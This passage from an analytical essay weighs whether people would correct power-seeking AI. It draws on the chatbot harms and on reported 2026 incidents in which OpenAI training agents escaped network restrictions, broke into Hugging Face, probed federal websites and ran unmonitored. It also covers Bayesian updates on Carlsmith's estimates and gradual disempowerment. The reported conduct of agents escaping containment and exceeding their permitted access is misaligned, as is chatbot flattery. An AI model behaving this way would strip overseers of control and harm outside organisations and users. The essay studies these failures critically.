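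Governments also moved faster. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced that it had joined 15 states in seeking answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. By contrast, no state sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users until nine months after the Raine family did. Four weeks after the family sued, Rob Bonta, the attorney general who later brought California's suit, was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He had less evidence then. Investigators could reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions in July, but a chatbot's part in a suicide is much harder to establish.

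In early September, OpenAI cited its summer pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop development when it could not make a system safe enough. But on 20 September, another agent got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot service. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the July attack were not enough. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

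The September incident is more worrying than GPT-4o's flattery because, according to OpenAI, the training signal correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, whereas GPT-4o did roughly what its training encouraged. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that models can acquire unwanted tendencies even when developers reward the right thing. It is weak evidence because the model was still in training and further penalties might have removed the behaviour. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

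OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Before resuming, it had teams of agents test its defences, and it fixed the weaknesses they used to find new ways to escape, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

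OpenAI therefore responded to this acute failure faster than it had to the chatbot harms. It is unclear whether the company also corrected the failure faster, because it has not published how often its agents escaped before and after the changes.

There are signs of partial correction, though OpenAI's monitoring seems to have improved more than its ability to stop a run or prevent an escape. In July the agents were active for days before OpenAI noticed, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first. In September, according to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the problem within minutes, and the agent is not known to have broken into another company. But the state alleges that the run continued for about two hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI had said in August that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a real violation within 30 minutes.

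Many of the failures were also less visible than the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose until late September that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity and was still analysing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (IANS, 2026).

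California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The higher figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

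Condon reports that OpenAI expects to pause training again as new problems emerge. Pausing may work as long as each failure is small. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is uncertain, but if he is even roughly right, the two months between the July and September incidents were a large part of the time available for correction.

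### How far the record should change someone's mind

Carlsmith's figures imply a 60 percent chance that people would correct power-seeking in time. Companies corrected the chatbot harms late and only partly, and one company brought a harmful model back. How far this record should lower the 60 percent estimate depends on how surprising the record would be if people were able to correct power-seeking.

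As an illustration, suppose a record this poor had an 80 percent chance if people would fail to correct power-seeking, and a 50 percent chance if they would succeed. The second figure is fairly high because the chatbot harm was rare, disputed and caused by something many users liked, so even a society that would deal well with a power grab might have been slow to correct it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that people would correct power-seeking is

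$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.48$$

This assumes that the chatbot record is fully relevant. Let $w$ be the probability that the two kinds of correction depend on the same motives and abilities. If they do not, the record provides no information about power-seeking and the original 60 percent stands. The result is then a weighted average:

$$P = w \times 0.48 + (1 - w) \times 0.60$$

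The next table repeats the calculation for three opinions about how likely such a poor record would be if people could correct power-seeking. In every row, the chance of such a record is still 80 percent if people could not correct it.

| Chance of such a poor record if people would correct power-seeking | Fully relevant ($w = 1$) | Half relevant ($w = 0.5$) | Poor guide ($w = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
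| 70% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| 50% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| 20% | 27% | 44% | 53% |

The two opposing arguments lead to different rows. Someone who thinks quick correction depends on the owner being alarmed should use the top row, because on that view people would be slow to fix flattery even if they would stop a power grab quickly. Someone who thinks the chatbots were the easy case should use the bottom row, because people able to correct a system that hides and resists should have been able to correct chatbots that did neither.

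Both arguments have some merit, so the middle row is a reasonable compromise. The two kinds of failure differ so much that the chatbot record is probably no more than half relevant. On these assumptions, that record should lower someone's confidence by about two to six percentage points.

With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, a fall from 60 to 54 percent would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe from about 5.1 to 5.9 percent. Even the lowest figure in the table, 27 percent, would raise it only to about 9 percent. His low and high estimates ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, so the chatbot record does very little to resolve the disagreement. It should have more effect on someone who was sure that visible failures always get fixed in time.

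The agent incidents are more relevant than the chatbot cases, but they give evidence both for and against correction. Suppose a costly response within weeks had an 80 percent chance if people would correct power-seeking and a 50 percent chance if they would not, and that another escape about two months later had a 50 percent chance in the first case and an 80 percent chance in the second. The two pieces of evidence would then cancel out. Someone who thinks a first repair usually fails even in well-run industries should give the September incident less weight, which would leave the incidents as modest evidence that people would correct power-seeking.

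### Gradual loss of control

The chatbot record is a better guide to a slower kind of failure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI systems conspiring against them. Companies and states would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, and individuals might choose it even for companionship. Institutions that no longer depended on people's work would have less reason to serve people's interests. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

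This does not require power-seeking misalignment, because the AI systems need not have objectives of their own. But the two could overlap. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. Its owner would then see a successful product and have no reason to be alarmed.

Gradual loss of control resembles the chatbot harms in most rows of the first table. Users choose the product and the developer profits from it. The harm is spread across many people, and experts can disagree for years about whether AI caused it. Nobody can point to a break-in or to the day control was lost. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the change and still fail to stop it, because companies that gained from replacing workers with AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

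We already have some evidence of this on a small scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, people asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

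Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these cases a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. As with GPT-4o's flattery, training on such ratings could reinforce the behaviour.

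The increase may only reflect a change in who gave feedback. Sharma and colleagues also measured mostly the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what users did afterwards. Two of the four researchers co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two papers are not entirely independent. To link these conversations to society as a whole, Sharma and colleagues speculate that people who rely on AI in this way could outcompete those who don't, and that important work would then gradually stop reflecting what anyone values.

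Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back, so they would be unlikely to lose power smoothly. The chatbot cases partly support him, since parents and state governments did push back. But the fastest successful protest came from users who wanted GPT-4o back, so public resistance can delay a correction as well as cause one.

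The pressure for correction also came mostly from parents, reporters, courts and attorneys general whose income and authority did not depend on the chatbots. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a gradual loss of control to AI would weaken these same people and institutions. Even the slow correction of chatbot harms might then be too optimistic a guide to the later stages of that loss.
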